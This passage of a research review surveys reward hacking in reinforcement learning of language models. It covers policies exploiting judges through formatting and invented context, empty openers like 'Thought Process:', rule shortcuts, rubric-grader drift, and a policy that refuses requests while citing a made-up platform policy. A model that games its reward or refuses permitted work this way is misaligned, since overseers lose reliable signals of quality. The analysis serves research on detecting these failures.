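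These controls also show that the problem doesn't affect all language-model verifiers. With general-verifier, a publicly released model that does write out its reasoning, the policy reached 60.6 on the mathematics benchmarks after training on Skywork-OR1, and 45.0 on GPQA-Diamond after training on WebInstruct-Verified. Both scores were higher than those from training with the rule-based checker. Huang and colleagues saw no sign of an exploit in either run, even though general-verifier had accepted 18.1% of the gibberish in their test.

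### A jump on questions outside the training data

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exploit found by accident during a project on getting models to abstain from unanswerable questions. Su trained four models with each of four reward mixes, 16 GRPO runs in all. One mix consisted entirely of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference and gave 1 if it judged the answer correct and 0 otherwise. It used a long grading prompt that OpenAI had written for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

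Fifteen of the runs looked normal. In the other, which trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone, the curves stayed flat for about 400 steps. Over the next few hundred steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct rose from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA and from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, which was not in the training data. Su became suspicious because a small model can't learn the answers to one set of factual questions by training on another.

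The check was a simple search of each response for the reference answer or its significant words. In a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o judged 47 responses (31.3%) correct, but 40 of those lacked the reference answer. Only 6.7% of all 150 responses contained it. (The post's opening summary gives 6.7% as a share of the accepted responses, but by these counts that share would be about 15%.) For the untrained model, 5.3% of responses were judged correct and 8.0% contained the reference. HotpotQA had the same kind of gap at the end of training, with 50.7% judged correct and 16.0% containing the reference.

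Text search is a crude check because it misses paraphrases and counts responses that mention the right answer but then settle on another. But for the untrained model, the two measures differ by less than three points, so these faults can hardly explain a 25-point gap.

The 31.3% is hard to reconcile with the 95% on the training curve. Su calls the end-of-training sample the cleaner snapshot but does not explain the difference. HotpotQA shows a smaller mismatch of the same kind, 95% against 50.7%. It is therefore uncertain how far the exploit had spread at its peak.

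Su had GPT-4o judge the same responses five times, and the share it accepted on SimpleQA stayed between 32% and 34%. Between 95% and 97% of individual responses got the same grade every time, so the acceptances were not just a few lucky verdicts. The policy had learned a style that GPT-4o consistently favoured. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a "Key context" section with made-up background, compared with at most 13%.

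To test whether the style was responsible, Su had GPT-4o rewrite responses from several models with headings and bullet points, without changing the answers, then submitted them to the same judge. In a second round, a newer OpenAI model did the rewriting. The table shows the percentage judged correct.

| Policy | Benchmark | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
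| Untrained | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Trained on mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Untrained | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Trained on mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

Reformatting raised the scores of the other policies' responses by 7 to 17 points. It slightly lowered the exploiting policy's scores in three of the four comparisons, and Su concludes that this policy's high scores came entirely from formatting it had already tuned to the judge. The fourth comparison doesn't fit that conclusion, because on SimpleQA, reformatting by GPT-4o raised the exploiting policy's score by 10 points, nearly as much as it raised the others.

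There are other reasons to doubt the word "entirely". Headings and bullets took the untrained model to at most 20% on SimpleQA, well below 31%, so the policy had found something more effective than general tidiness. The invented context may have helped, since it is content rather than formatting and makes a wrong answer look supported. The rewriting model may also have known some of the correct answers and included them. Searching the reformatted responses for the reference answers would have tested this, but Su doesn't report doing so. The experiment does establish that GPT-4o's verdicts depend on more than the answer, and formatting probably accounts for a good part of this.

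Su later switched to a five-line grading prompt at temperature zero and has not seen an exploit since, in many more runs. This is encouraging but not strong evidence that the new prompt is safer. Only 12 of the original 16 runs used the question-answering judge, and the policy exploited it in one of them. At that rate, there would be about a one-in-three chance of seeing no exploit in another 12 runs with the old prompt. Su also uses the new judge for both training and evaluation, so a more gradual exploit would be hard to notice.

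### Held-out questions and a shared judge

Su's policy learned to write responses that GPT-4o accepts, and that skill carries over very well to new questions. The SimpleQA curve therefore did not show that the policy had become more accurate, even though it came from a held-out set. The exploit depends on the judge, so it will work wherever that judge does the scoring.

Two other experiments had the same result with different tasks and verifiers. One of them, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), trained a policy on a deliberately degraded verifier while an exact verifier also scored every response. After 150 steps, the degraded verifier gave an average score of 0.940 on 96 held-out problems, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Two runs that trained on the exact verifier instead reached 0.838 and 0.905.

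*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes training an agent, a model that carries out a task over many actions, against a learned model that scores individual actions. On validation tasks, the agent's score from the learned model kept rising throughout training, while its success rate peaked and then declined.

Moya and colleagues prove more generally that a monitor whose only information about correctness comes from the verifier cannot distinguish a run in which every accepted response is correct from one in which some are wrong. This holds even if the monitor has access to everything the run produces, including prompts, responses, verdicts, and the policy's parameters and gradients. The verifier would return the same verdicts in both cases, so any alarm is equally likely in both. Held-out questions scored by the same verifier don't help, since they only add more verdicts of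 the same kind.

The theorem allows any combination of the accepted responses to be correct. People reading a training curve can usually rule out some combinations, because they know that a single brace is not a correct answer to a problem about adding three fractions, and that a model with four billion parameters does not go from 5% to 95% on obscure facts in a few hundred steps. Su became suspicious because of this kind of outside knowledge. If the SimpleQA score had risen only from 5% to 12%, it would have looked like a modest success.

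Checking answers with a different judge provides information that more questions cannot, as long as that judge does not share the verifier's weaknesses. GPT-4o worked as an oracle for Huang and colleagues, even though it had labeled the data used to fine-tune the verifier. In Su's run, GPT-4o was the judge that the policy had exploited, and a plain text search worked better as a check.

### When the reward comes from the reasoning steps

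A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas the verifiers above judge only the final answer. The step scores give the policy a training signal even on questions it never answers correctly. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) tested such a model as the only source of reward. They set the reward to the product of the scores that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave to the steps of a response.

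Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 31.16% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, after training on one reward and 71.11% after training on a rule-based answer check. On MATH-500 the scores were 14.20% and 39.80%. The scores come from two separate runs, although Gupta and Joshi's survey prints the GSM8K figures with an arrow between them, as if accuracy had dropped during training. The difference shows how much worse the first reward was than the rule-based check, but not when the damage occurred or what the curve looked like.

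A 7-billion-parameter policy was barely affected, scoring 92.00% on GSM8K compared with 92.33%. Its larger size may be the reason, but the training setups also differed. Training updated all of the smaller policy's weights and limited its responses to 512 tokens. The larger policy was trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, and its responses could reach 2,048 tokens.

Agrawal and colleagues publish reward curves from a different experiment, in which the policy trained only on hard questions. To choose them, they first trained the small model for one pass with the rule-based check, then kept the questions on which every sampled answer was still wrong. The process reward climbed quickly while the reward for correct answers stayed almost flat, which looks like a typical exploit. But on these questions the reward for correct answers stayed near zero under all three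 methods they compared, including plain GRPO.

The benchmark scores are evidence against reading those curves as a collapse. After training on the hard MATH questions, the policy with the process reward scored 64.52% on GSM8K and 36.40% on MATH-500, compared with 49.43% and 20.00% for plain GRPO trained on the same questions. Checked accuracy may stay flat only because the training questions are too hard to show progress, while the policy improves on easier ones.

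Agrawal and colleagues trained a policy on one process reward model, then scored its responses with a second, Math-Shepherd, which was not used in that training. The policy averaged 0.508 under the first model and 0.033 under Math-Shepherd. A policy trained with their method, VeriGate, averaged 0.201 and 0.142. Both policies got under 2% of the answers right, so checked accuracy could not have separated them. The two reward models may use their scales differently, but that would not explain why the policies' order reverses between them. The first policy had most likely learned to score well on the particular reward model it was trained on. Its wrong answers with high process scores tended to be long and to repeat certain stylistic words.

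VeriGate differs mainly in when it uses the process reward model. If a group has both correct and wrong responses, only the answer check counts. If every response is wrong, VeriGate uses the process scores. Adding this condition to the run that had ended at 31.16% on GSM8K raised its accuracy to 71.00%, with the same process reward model and the same product of scores. The policy could still exploit the process scores, but only in groups with no correct response to displace.

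Combining the two rewards with fixed weights is less safe. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes video-editing agents trained on a reward for the finished result plus a weighted reward for individual turns. From about the 30th update, the turn reward kept rising while the result reward declined. The agents were using up their limited turns on actions that scored well, and 44.1% of attempts ran out of turns before delivering anything, compared with 0.3% when only the result was rewarded. Reducing the weight of the turn reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. In runs like these, the two rewards have to be logged separately, because their weighted sum can keep rising while the result reward falls.

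### A checker that makes no mistakes

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found the same divergence when the verifier was a deterministic program rather than a learned judge. Their tasks describe a number of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and ask for a logical rule that separates them, for example that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The program applies the proposed rule to the trains in the task and checks that it labels every train correctly. A policy can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name. The program runs as written, but it doesn't check whether the answer is the kind of rule the task asks for.

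To catch answers that list names instead of stating a rule, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars, leave colours and other attributes unchanged, and run the same answer again. A real rule still works, but a list of names fails because the names no longer exist. Each response gets two scores that differ only if it depends on the names, which makes the reward gap unusually easy to interpret.

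They trained Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open reasoning model, in two runs of about 500 steps that differed only in which check supplied the reward, on a scale up to 10. With the original check, both scores rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept rising while the score under renaming levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. When the stricter renaming check supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero throughout. This is a better control than Huang and colleagues had, because the verifiers differed only in the loophole.

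Checked accuracy plateaued here, whereas in mathematics it fell. One likely reason is that the policy kept solving the easier tasks properly and listed names only where it could not find a rule. Helff and colleagues did not break down the training run by difficulty, but they saw this pattern in models that developers had already released. Of 498 answers that passed only by naming trains or cars, 458 came from the harder half of the difficulty levels. GRPO's arithmetic also favours an exploit most at these levels. Longer training may add to the problem. Olmo 3 32B never used the shortcut in 1,000 tasks, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had the same setup but more reinforcement learning, used it 13 times.

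A deterministic checker can thus be easier to exploit than a language model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* includes a run with a language-model judge in which the true score on held-out problems rose from 0.731 to 0.865, about as high as training on the exact verifier achieved. The gap between the judge's score and the true score was only 0.036. By the end, the judge was giving the policy a perfect average of 1.000 on the training problems, which on its own would look like the worst curve in this section.

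## Slower divergence under rubric graders and open-ended judges

Verifier reward and checked quality can still diverge when the verifier scores responses against a rubric instead of a reference answer. The curves usually separate gradually over hundreds of steps, whereas a run in mathematics might show a sudden jump.

### How many verdicts become one reward

A medical rubric might ask whether the response names the likely diagnosis, lists three warning signs and advises seeing a doctor. The verifier answers yes or no for each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the weighted share of credited criteria as the reward:

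$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier credits it and 0 otherwise. Some rubrics use negative weights for things a response should avoid, but the ones in this study did not.

With 20 criteria of equal weight, one wrongly credited criterion adds 0.05 to the reward. GRPO still reinforces the exploit, but more weakly. If the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, the extra criterion raises a response's advantage by 0.5, whereas under a yes-or-no verifier that accepts half of the group, an accepted response's advantage is 2 higher than a rejected one's. Even after the exploit has spread to every response, it has raised verifier reward by only 0.05. The policy can also keep answering the question, because it can exploit one criterion and actually meet the rest.

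Each exploit may still spread along the S-shaped curve of the growth model, but the reward curve adds up many small exploits that start at different times, so it should look like a steady climb. Exploits that work on many prompts will spread faster than others. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across prompts, so a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary earns credit on nearly all of them. The same habit doesn't help the policy meet a criterion that asks for a particular fact about a particular disease.

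### A weak verifier, a strong verifier and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open-weight model. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's responses to 300 held-out prompts with the same rubrics. On responses from the starting model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

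To see what the policy is learning at a given point, they look only at criteria that the verifier credits at one checkpoint and did not credit at the one before. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. Here is an invented example with a single response:

| Criterion | Weight | Verifier, step 100 | Verifier, step 125 | Panel judges accepting, step 125 |
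|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the likely diagnosis | 5 | no | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Explains why to avoid ibuprofen | 4 | no | yes | 0 of 3 |
| Lists three warning signs | 3 | no | yes | 1 of 3 |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 2 | yes | yes | 0 of 3 |

The first three criteria are newly credited and have a total weight of 12. Of these, all three judges reject only the ibuprofen criterion, which has a weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 4/12, or 33%. The last criterion is wrong too, but it doesn't count toward the rate because the verifier had already credited it at step 100.

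The panel's reward credits a criterion only when all three judges accept it. In the example, verifier reward is 1.00 and panel reward is 5/14, about 0.36. Disputed criteria, such as the warning signs, therefore widen the reward gap but do not count as exploitation.

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Verifier reward climbed steeply in both runs. Panel reward in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped improving, while in science it rose only from 0.30 to 0.36. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, verifier and panel rewards stayed close together. The exploitation rate showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

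Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both earned higher panel rewards than the 7-billion-parameter model, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The level of the exploitation rate is hard to interpret because sampling a new response can flip a verdict between checkpoints, even if the policy has stopped changing. In that case, a criterion that the verifier credits half of the time will be newly credited at one checkpoint in four, compared with about one in twenty for a criterion it credits 95% of the time. Borderline criteria, where the verifier is probably most error-prone, are therefore overrepresented among new credits. The rate could also rise because real improvement has largely stopped and these flips make up a larger share of the new credits. Repeated samples from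 an unchanged model would measure this effect. The reward curves also diverge, and they do not have this problem.

The divergence had no single trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to describe and sort 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. The most common type, at 32.9%, was full credit for a criterion with several required parts when the response met only some of them. In another 21.1%, the response was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. These proportions barely changed during training, while the number of wrong credits grew. The categories describe how the verifiers err but not what makes them vulnerable. Wang and colleagues raise this limitation and address it with their deliberately biased judge.

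HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, provides an outside check because neither its physician-written rubrics nor its grader, GPT-4.1, came from the training setup.

| Step | HealthBench, trained with GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench, trained with GPT-OSS-120B | Panel reward, medical run with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.246 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.365 |
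| 250 | 0.291 | 0.307 | 0.379 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 | 0.369 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 | 0.379 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 | 0.360 |

The run with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then declined. Mahmoud and colleagues report that it had lost a quarter of its earlier gain by step 450, but the loss calculated from their published scores is 19%. The decline did not show in verifier reward, which was highest at or near the end of every run. Each curve comes from a single training run. They also propose a warning signal that is computed from the policy's token probabilities and needs no panel.

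Yang and colleagues found a similar bend with a different policy, Qwen3-8B. Their replication is only partly independent, because both teams are from Scale AI and used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's responses to HealthBench-Hard, which was not in the training data. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. When the policy was trained on science prompts, the score from Claude on a separate science benchmark fell further, from 67.5% to about 46%, though by then every response hit the length limit.

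A constant difference in strictness can't produce these curves. A judge that always scores 10 points too high would produce a higher curve of the same shape. When one score rises and the other falls, the policy must have changed in a way that the two judges score differently. This doesn't show which judge is right, and Yang and colleagues accept that Claude's errors might have changed along with the policy.

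They also tested whether fixed criteria encourage shortcuts by leaving a random half of each rubric out of the reward at every step, so that a shortcut satisfying one criterion earned reward only about half of the time. On the science benchmark, Claude's score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. The smaller drop is consistent with fixed criteria encouraging shortcuts, but most of the decline remained, and there was only one run per condition.

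Verifier strength also matters when the verifier gives only a yes-or-no verdict. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the rate at which one verifier accepted held-out answers rose from 0.57 to 0.91 without a detectable gain in accuracy. With weaker verifiers, accuracy fell, in one case from about 0.33 to 0.02.

### A small gap and a worse response

In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the verifier and the panel largely agreed, yet the responses may have become worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel models compare the final policy's responses with the starting model's. The panel preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not.

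The judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The final policy scored 1.07 points higher than the starting model on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance, 2.91 lower on conciseness and 1.02 lower overall.

The reward gap may stay small because the rubrics mostly reward adding material. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or other unwanted content. A policy can therefore gain reward by adding material, even if the verifier produces no false positives. For example, if a rubric rewards mentioning a symptom and the response mentions it, the verifier correctly gives credit, and the panel gives the same credit because it uses the same rubric.

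The comparison without a rubric was, however, somewhat biased against long responses. The prompt told the judges to score a response listing many items with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. Its scale for factual correctness also counts errors, which penalises a long response even if no higher a proportion of its claims is wrong. When the policy satisfied more of the criteria that reward content, its answers to the same prompt tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of them (−0.01). The evidence that the responses became bloated is therefore stronger than the evidence that they became less reliable.

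A higher HealthBench score does not establish that responses improved overall, because 76.1% of the benchmark's rubric weight also rewards content. The run with GPT-OSS-120B raised its HealthBench score from 0.214 to 0.316, but judges without a rubric rated the final policy's HealthBench responses 0.24 points lower overall than the starting model's. A better verifier did reduce the drop in overall rating on the training rubrics' own medical prompts, from 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini to 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B.

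### A reference judge with the same blind spot

A small reward gap can also mean that the reference judge makes the same mistake as the verifier. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong verifier. Liu and Yu's team fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the reference judge's 0-to-9 scores for how well a response carries out an instruction. Some of these verifiers gave a score directly, while others were trained on the judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Each verifier then supplied the reward for policies that trained for up to 1,200 steps.

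The curves diverged as usual with the verifiers that did not reason. Most policies reached a verifier reward of 9, while the reference score rose and then fell. Larger verifiers raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

With reasoning verifiers of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference score also kept rising, so this looked like the successful run from the curves alone. The score climbed slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster.

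Liu and colleagues then read responses from one of the policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, citing a platform policy against writing text. It then added an end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. The reference judge gave this response a 9 on the grounds that the refusal was correct. The policy used this strategy consistently across the 100 responses they inspected.

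Rewriting the reference judge's prompt to target the trick did not help. The responses also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge on a separate benchmark, Arena-Hard, where the policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5. However, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models, and Liu and colleagues do not report how another developer's judge scored the same responses. A panel that credits a response only when every judge accepts it would be harder to fool, because only one judge has to recognise the refusal. A simple count of refusals would also be harder to fool.

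The verifiers probably learned the blind spot from the reference judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped the training stage that used this reasoning and trained reasoning verifiers only to match the judge's scores, the resulting policies scored well with the verifier but not with the reference judge. Yet before they were used to train policies, the two kinds of verifier agreed with the reference judge almost equally. At 4 billion parameters, Krippendorff's alpha (where 100 is perfect agreement) was 85.94 with the reasoning stage and 85.10 without it.

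GPT-OSS-120B looked robust in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, but those ended before step 500. The rubric format may also have protected it. A refusal can get a high overall score from a judge that treats the invented policy as real, but it lacks the facts a medical rubric requires. The single overall score may also explain the sudden rise, because one strategy raised scores on every prompt at once.

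### How well agreement predicts the outcome

It would be convenient to choose a verifier by measuring its agreement with a strong judge before training. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this with 12 verifiers on medical, legal and financial tasks. Three frontier models provided the reference verdicts and also scored the trained policies. These are some of the HealthBench results for Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.33 before training:

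| Verifier | Accuracy against reference judges | F1 | Score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

F1 combines precision and recall. GPT oss 20B had a higher F1 than Grok 4.20 but produced a much weaker policy. Qwen3 8B matched Gemma 4 26B on F1, yet every policy trained with it ended far below its starting score, and Plesner and colleagues could not determine why. The smaller differences mean little, because each policy score comes from one run and the agreement figures come from only 40 tasks.

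Measures of a verifier such as accuracy and F1 predict scores loosely, and how loosely depends on which runs are included. Without the Qwen3 8B verifier, accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores associated with the choice of verifier, and F1 for 47%. Among runs that trained the 8-billion-parameter policy, including those with the Qwen3 8B verifier, the best single measure accounted for only about 10%.

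These results conflict with those of Mahmoud and colleagues less than the title suggests. Plesner and colleagues trained on HealthBench for about 100 steps, with 960 responses per step. Mahmoud and colleagues' settings imply about 2,000 responses per step, so each of their runs had generated about as many responses by step 50. At that point, their two medical runs were practically tied on HealthBench (0.2445 and 0.2447). The difference was 0.012 at step 100 and 0.039 at step 450. If they had stopped at step 50, they could have concluded that the cheap verifier was good enough.

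Agreement on a fixed set of responses is also not the same as agreement on responses the policy writes later, as *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) stresses. GPT-4o-mini's 82.9% agreement on medical responses from the starting model did not look alarming, and its macro-averaged F1 against human medical experts, 76.3, was only about four points below the panel's. GRPO also learns from reward differences within a group of responses, and a verifier that is accurate on average can still fail to separate those responses. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore separately measures how often a judge gives every response in a group the same reward.

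The findings on GPT-OSS-120B are harder to reconcile. On Plesner and colleagues' financial tasks, GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest accuracy of eight verifiers, 0.90, but the policy trained against it scored only 0.38, while policies trained against six of the others scored 0.45 or 0.46. By the end of the GPT-OSS-120B run, 96% of responses were hitting the length limit, which may have affected the result.

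Both studies find that a very weak verifier can do harm. With LFM2 24B as the verifier, the smallest policy's HealthBench score fell from 0.29 to 0.03. It is still unclear whether policies exploit verifiers of intermediate strength, because Plesner and colleagues did not test for exploitation and compared final scores, which cannot show whether a reward gap had started to widen.

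## Response length collapses or grows, depending on what the verifier accepts

Some exploits change response length drastically, although few verifiers score length. The average length moves towards that of the accepted response the policy can most easily learn to produce. This might be a two-word opening phrase or an answer that keeps making further points until it hits the token limit.

GRPO has a length bias of its own. In its original form, the objective averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses, so the weight on each token is the advantage divided by the response's length:

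$$\text{weight per token} = \frac{A_i}{|y_i|}$$

GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by its length in tokens. If the verifier accepts a 3-token exploit and a 600-token correct solution in the same group, both have the same advantage, but each token of the exploit gets 200 times as much weight. Among rejected responses, long ones are penalised less per token. GRPO therefore favours short responses when the verifier accepts them and long ones when it rejects them. Gupta and Joshi mention a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division by length.

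### A policy that stopped after its first line

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 30,000 questions from the web dataset WebInstructSub. They used REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method than GRPO, with four responses per question and a small KL penalty. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each response with the reference answer and returned yes or no.

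During the run, mean response length dropped sharply to fewer than 30 tokens, while KL divergence surged. The whole collapse happened within one pass through the questions, which takes about 234 rounds of sampling at 128 questions per round.

After training, Zhao and colleagues gave the policy about 5,000 other questions from the same dataset. Of its responses, 94.26% were just "Thought Process:", 3.00% were "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and 1.98% were one of eleven similar openers. The judge still marked about 90% of the responses correct.

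Zhao and colleagues give no curve of independently checked accuracy. By the end of the run, checked accuracy must have been close to zero and the reward gap about 0.9, because the responses were just an opening phrase with no answer. Without the curve, we can't tell whether the policy had been getting better at the questions before the collapse, or whether accuracy began to fall before length did.

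The judge was not a poor one by the usual measure. On 500 ordinary responses it agreed closely with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88). Zhao and colleagues later gave it empty-handed responses on five datasets, with a prompt that told it to reject unclear or incomplete solutions. These are the percentages it accepted:

| Response | Multi-subject RLVR | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
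|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thought process:" | 67.0 | 68.3 | 90.9 | 87.8 | 82.3 |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 70.5 | 66.7 | 90.8 | 86.1 | 76.7 |
| A single colon | 49.2 | 66.7 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 49.3 |
| Average of ten such responses | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 |
| The same average, judge not shown the question | 4.9 | 50.1 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |

The last row helps explain why a large model would accept two words as a solution. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own answer, ignoring the response. A judge can't do this without the question, and when it was withheld, false positives nearly vanished on four of the datasets. On NaturalReasoning, the judge still accepted half of the responses, so there must be another cause as well.

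The table also shows that the judge would accept shorter responses than the one the policy settled on. A colon works almost as well as the opener on three of the five datasets, but a language model rarely answers a question with only a colon, whereas many genuine solutions begin with an opening phrase. The policy can turn such a solution into the exploit by stopping after the first line. Only the end-of-response token has to become more likely at that point to remove several hundred tokens, which is probably why length fell so abruptly.

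### Ten seeds with one judge

Zhao and colleagues describe a single collapsed run. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, trained policies with GRPO against a yes-or-no judge, Qwen3-30B, using ten random seeds per condition. They didn't show the policies any responses that fool the judge. Five of the ten runs collapsed on MATH, and three of ten on GSM8K. According to Gupta and Joshi, the collapsed MATH runs mostly locked into empty outputs within about 170 steps, and 88% of the false positives were empty. An empty response is the extreme case of stopping early, since its first token is the end marker.

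Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the judge to reject strings that had fooled it. With this judge, no run collapsed on either dataset. The mean number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. With the original judge, the mean was almost four times the median, which suggests that a few runs produced most of the false positives.

A stable length curve from one run is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe. If half of all runs with a verifier collapse, a developer who trains three policies has a one-in-eight chance of seeing no collapse.

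### A collapse without a known cause

The most extreme fall in length occurred in a run graded by rubric. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on HealthBench with LFM2 24B as the verifier, and the model's mean response length fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. Without a test for exploitation, it is unclear whether the model was exploiting the verifier.

LFM2 24B graded barely better than chance. Its published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it credited about three quarters of the criteria that a response met and two thirds of those the response did not meet. Youden's index is then about 0.08, so writing a better answer raised the reward very little. A one-token response may have received a slightly higher reward, because HealthBench rubrics subtract points for harmful or unwanted content and such a response contains none. But the runs had no effective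 KL penalty, so the policy could instead have drifted into one-token responses under an almost uninformative reward.

The verifier's own reward between steps 9 and 49 would help decide between these explanations. If it rose as the responses shrank, the policy was exploiting the verifier, but if it stayed flat or fell, training had broken down in some other way.

A policy can also fail without its responses getting shorter. In Plesner and colleagues' failed runs with Qwen3 8B as the verifier, responses grew slowly or hardly at all, so the length curve would have given little reason to suspect a problem.

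### When more text earns more

Other exploits make responses longer. The policy in Su's run added headings and invented background, and the fine-tuned verifier in Huang and colleagues' experiment accepted long gibberish as well as single symbols. A policy that mixes short and long exploits could keep a normal mean length even if it hardly ever writes an ordinary response.

Under a rubric, growth is the normal direction, because most criteria give credit for including something. Mahmoud and colleagues report how much mean length grew in each of their four main runs:

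| Field | Verifier | Growth in mean length | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 4.1 times | rising |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 2.8 times | no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 2.4 times | rising |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 1.6 times | no upward trend |

Within each field, responses grew more under the weak verifier. But responses in the medical run with the strong verifier grew more than those in the science run with the weak one, so no single threshold for length growth separates the runs with rising exploitation from the others. Length growth is more useful for comparing two verifiers on the same prompts than for detecting exploitation in a single run.

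Plesner and colleagues found that responses grew longer with every verifier they used on PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial questions with expert rubrics. Mean length rose from about 1,900 tokens for law and 2,400 for finance to about 4,900 for both, just under the 5,000-token limit. Because this happened with every verifier, the errors of any particular one are unlikely to be the main cause. Plesner and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether the added length is useful elaboration or padding or exploitation.

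When the mean length is this close to the limit, the share of responses that the program cuts off is more informative than the mean. By the end of training, that share ranged from 35% to 96% across runs. The largest share was in the finance run with GPT-OSS-120B, where it rose from 9% to 96%.

Repetition can help to identify padding. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a run with a different flaw in its reward. Whenever a response earned a positive verifier reward, it also received a bonus

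$$\alpha \exp(\ell)$$

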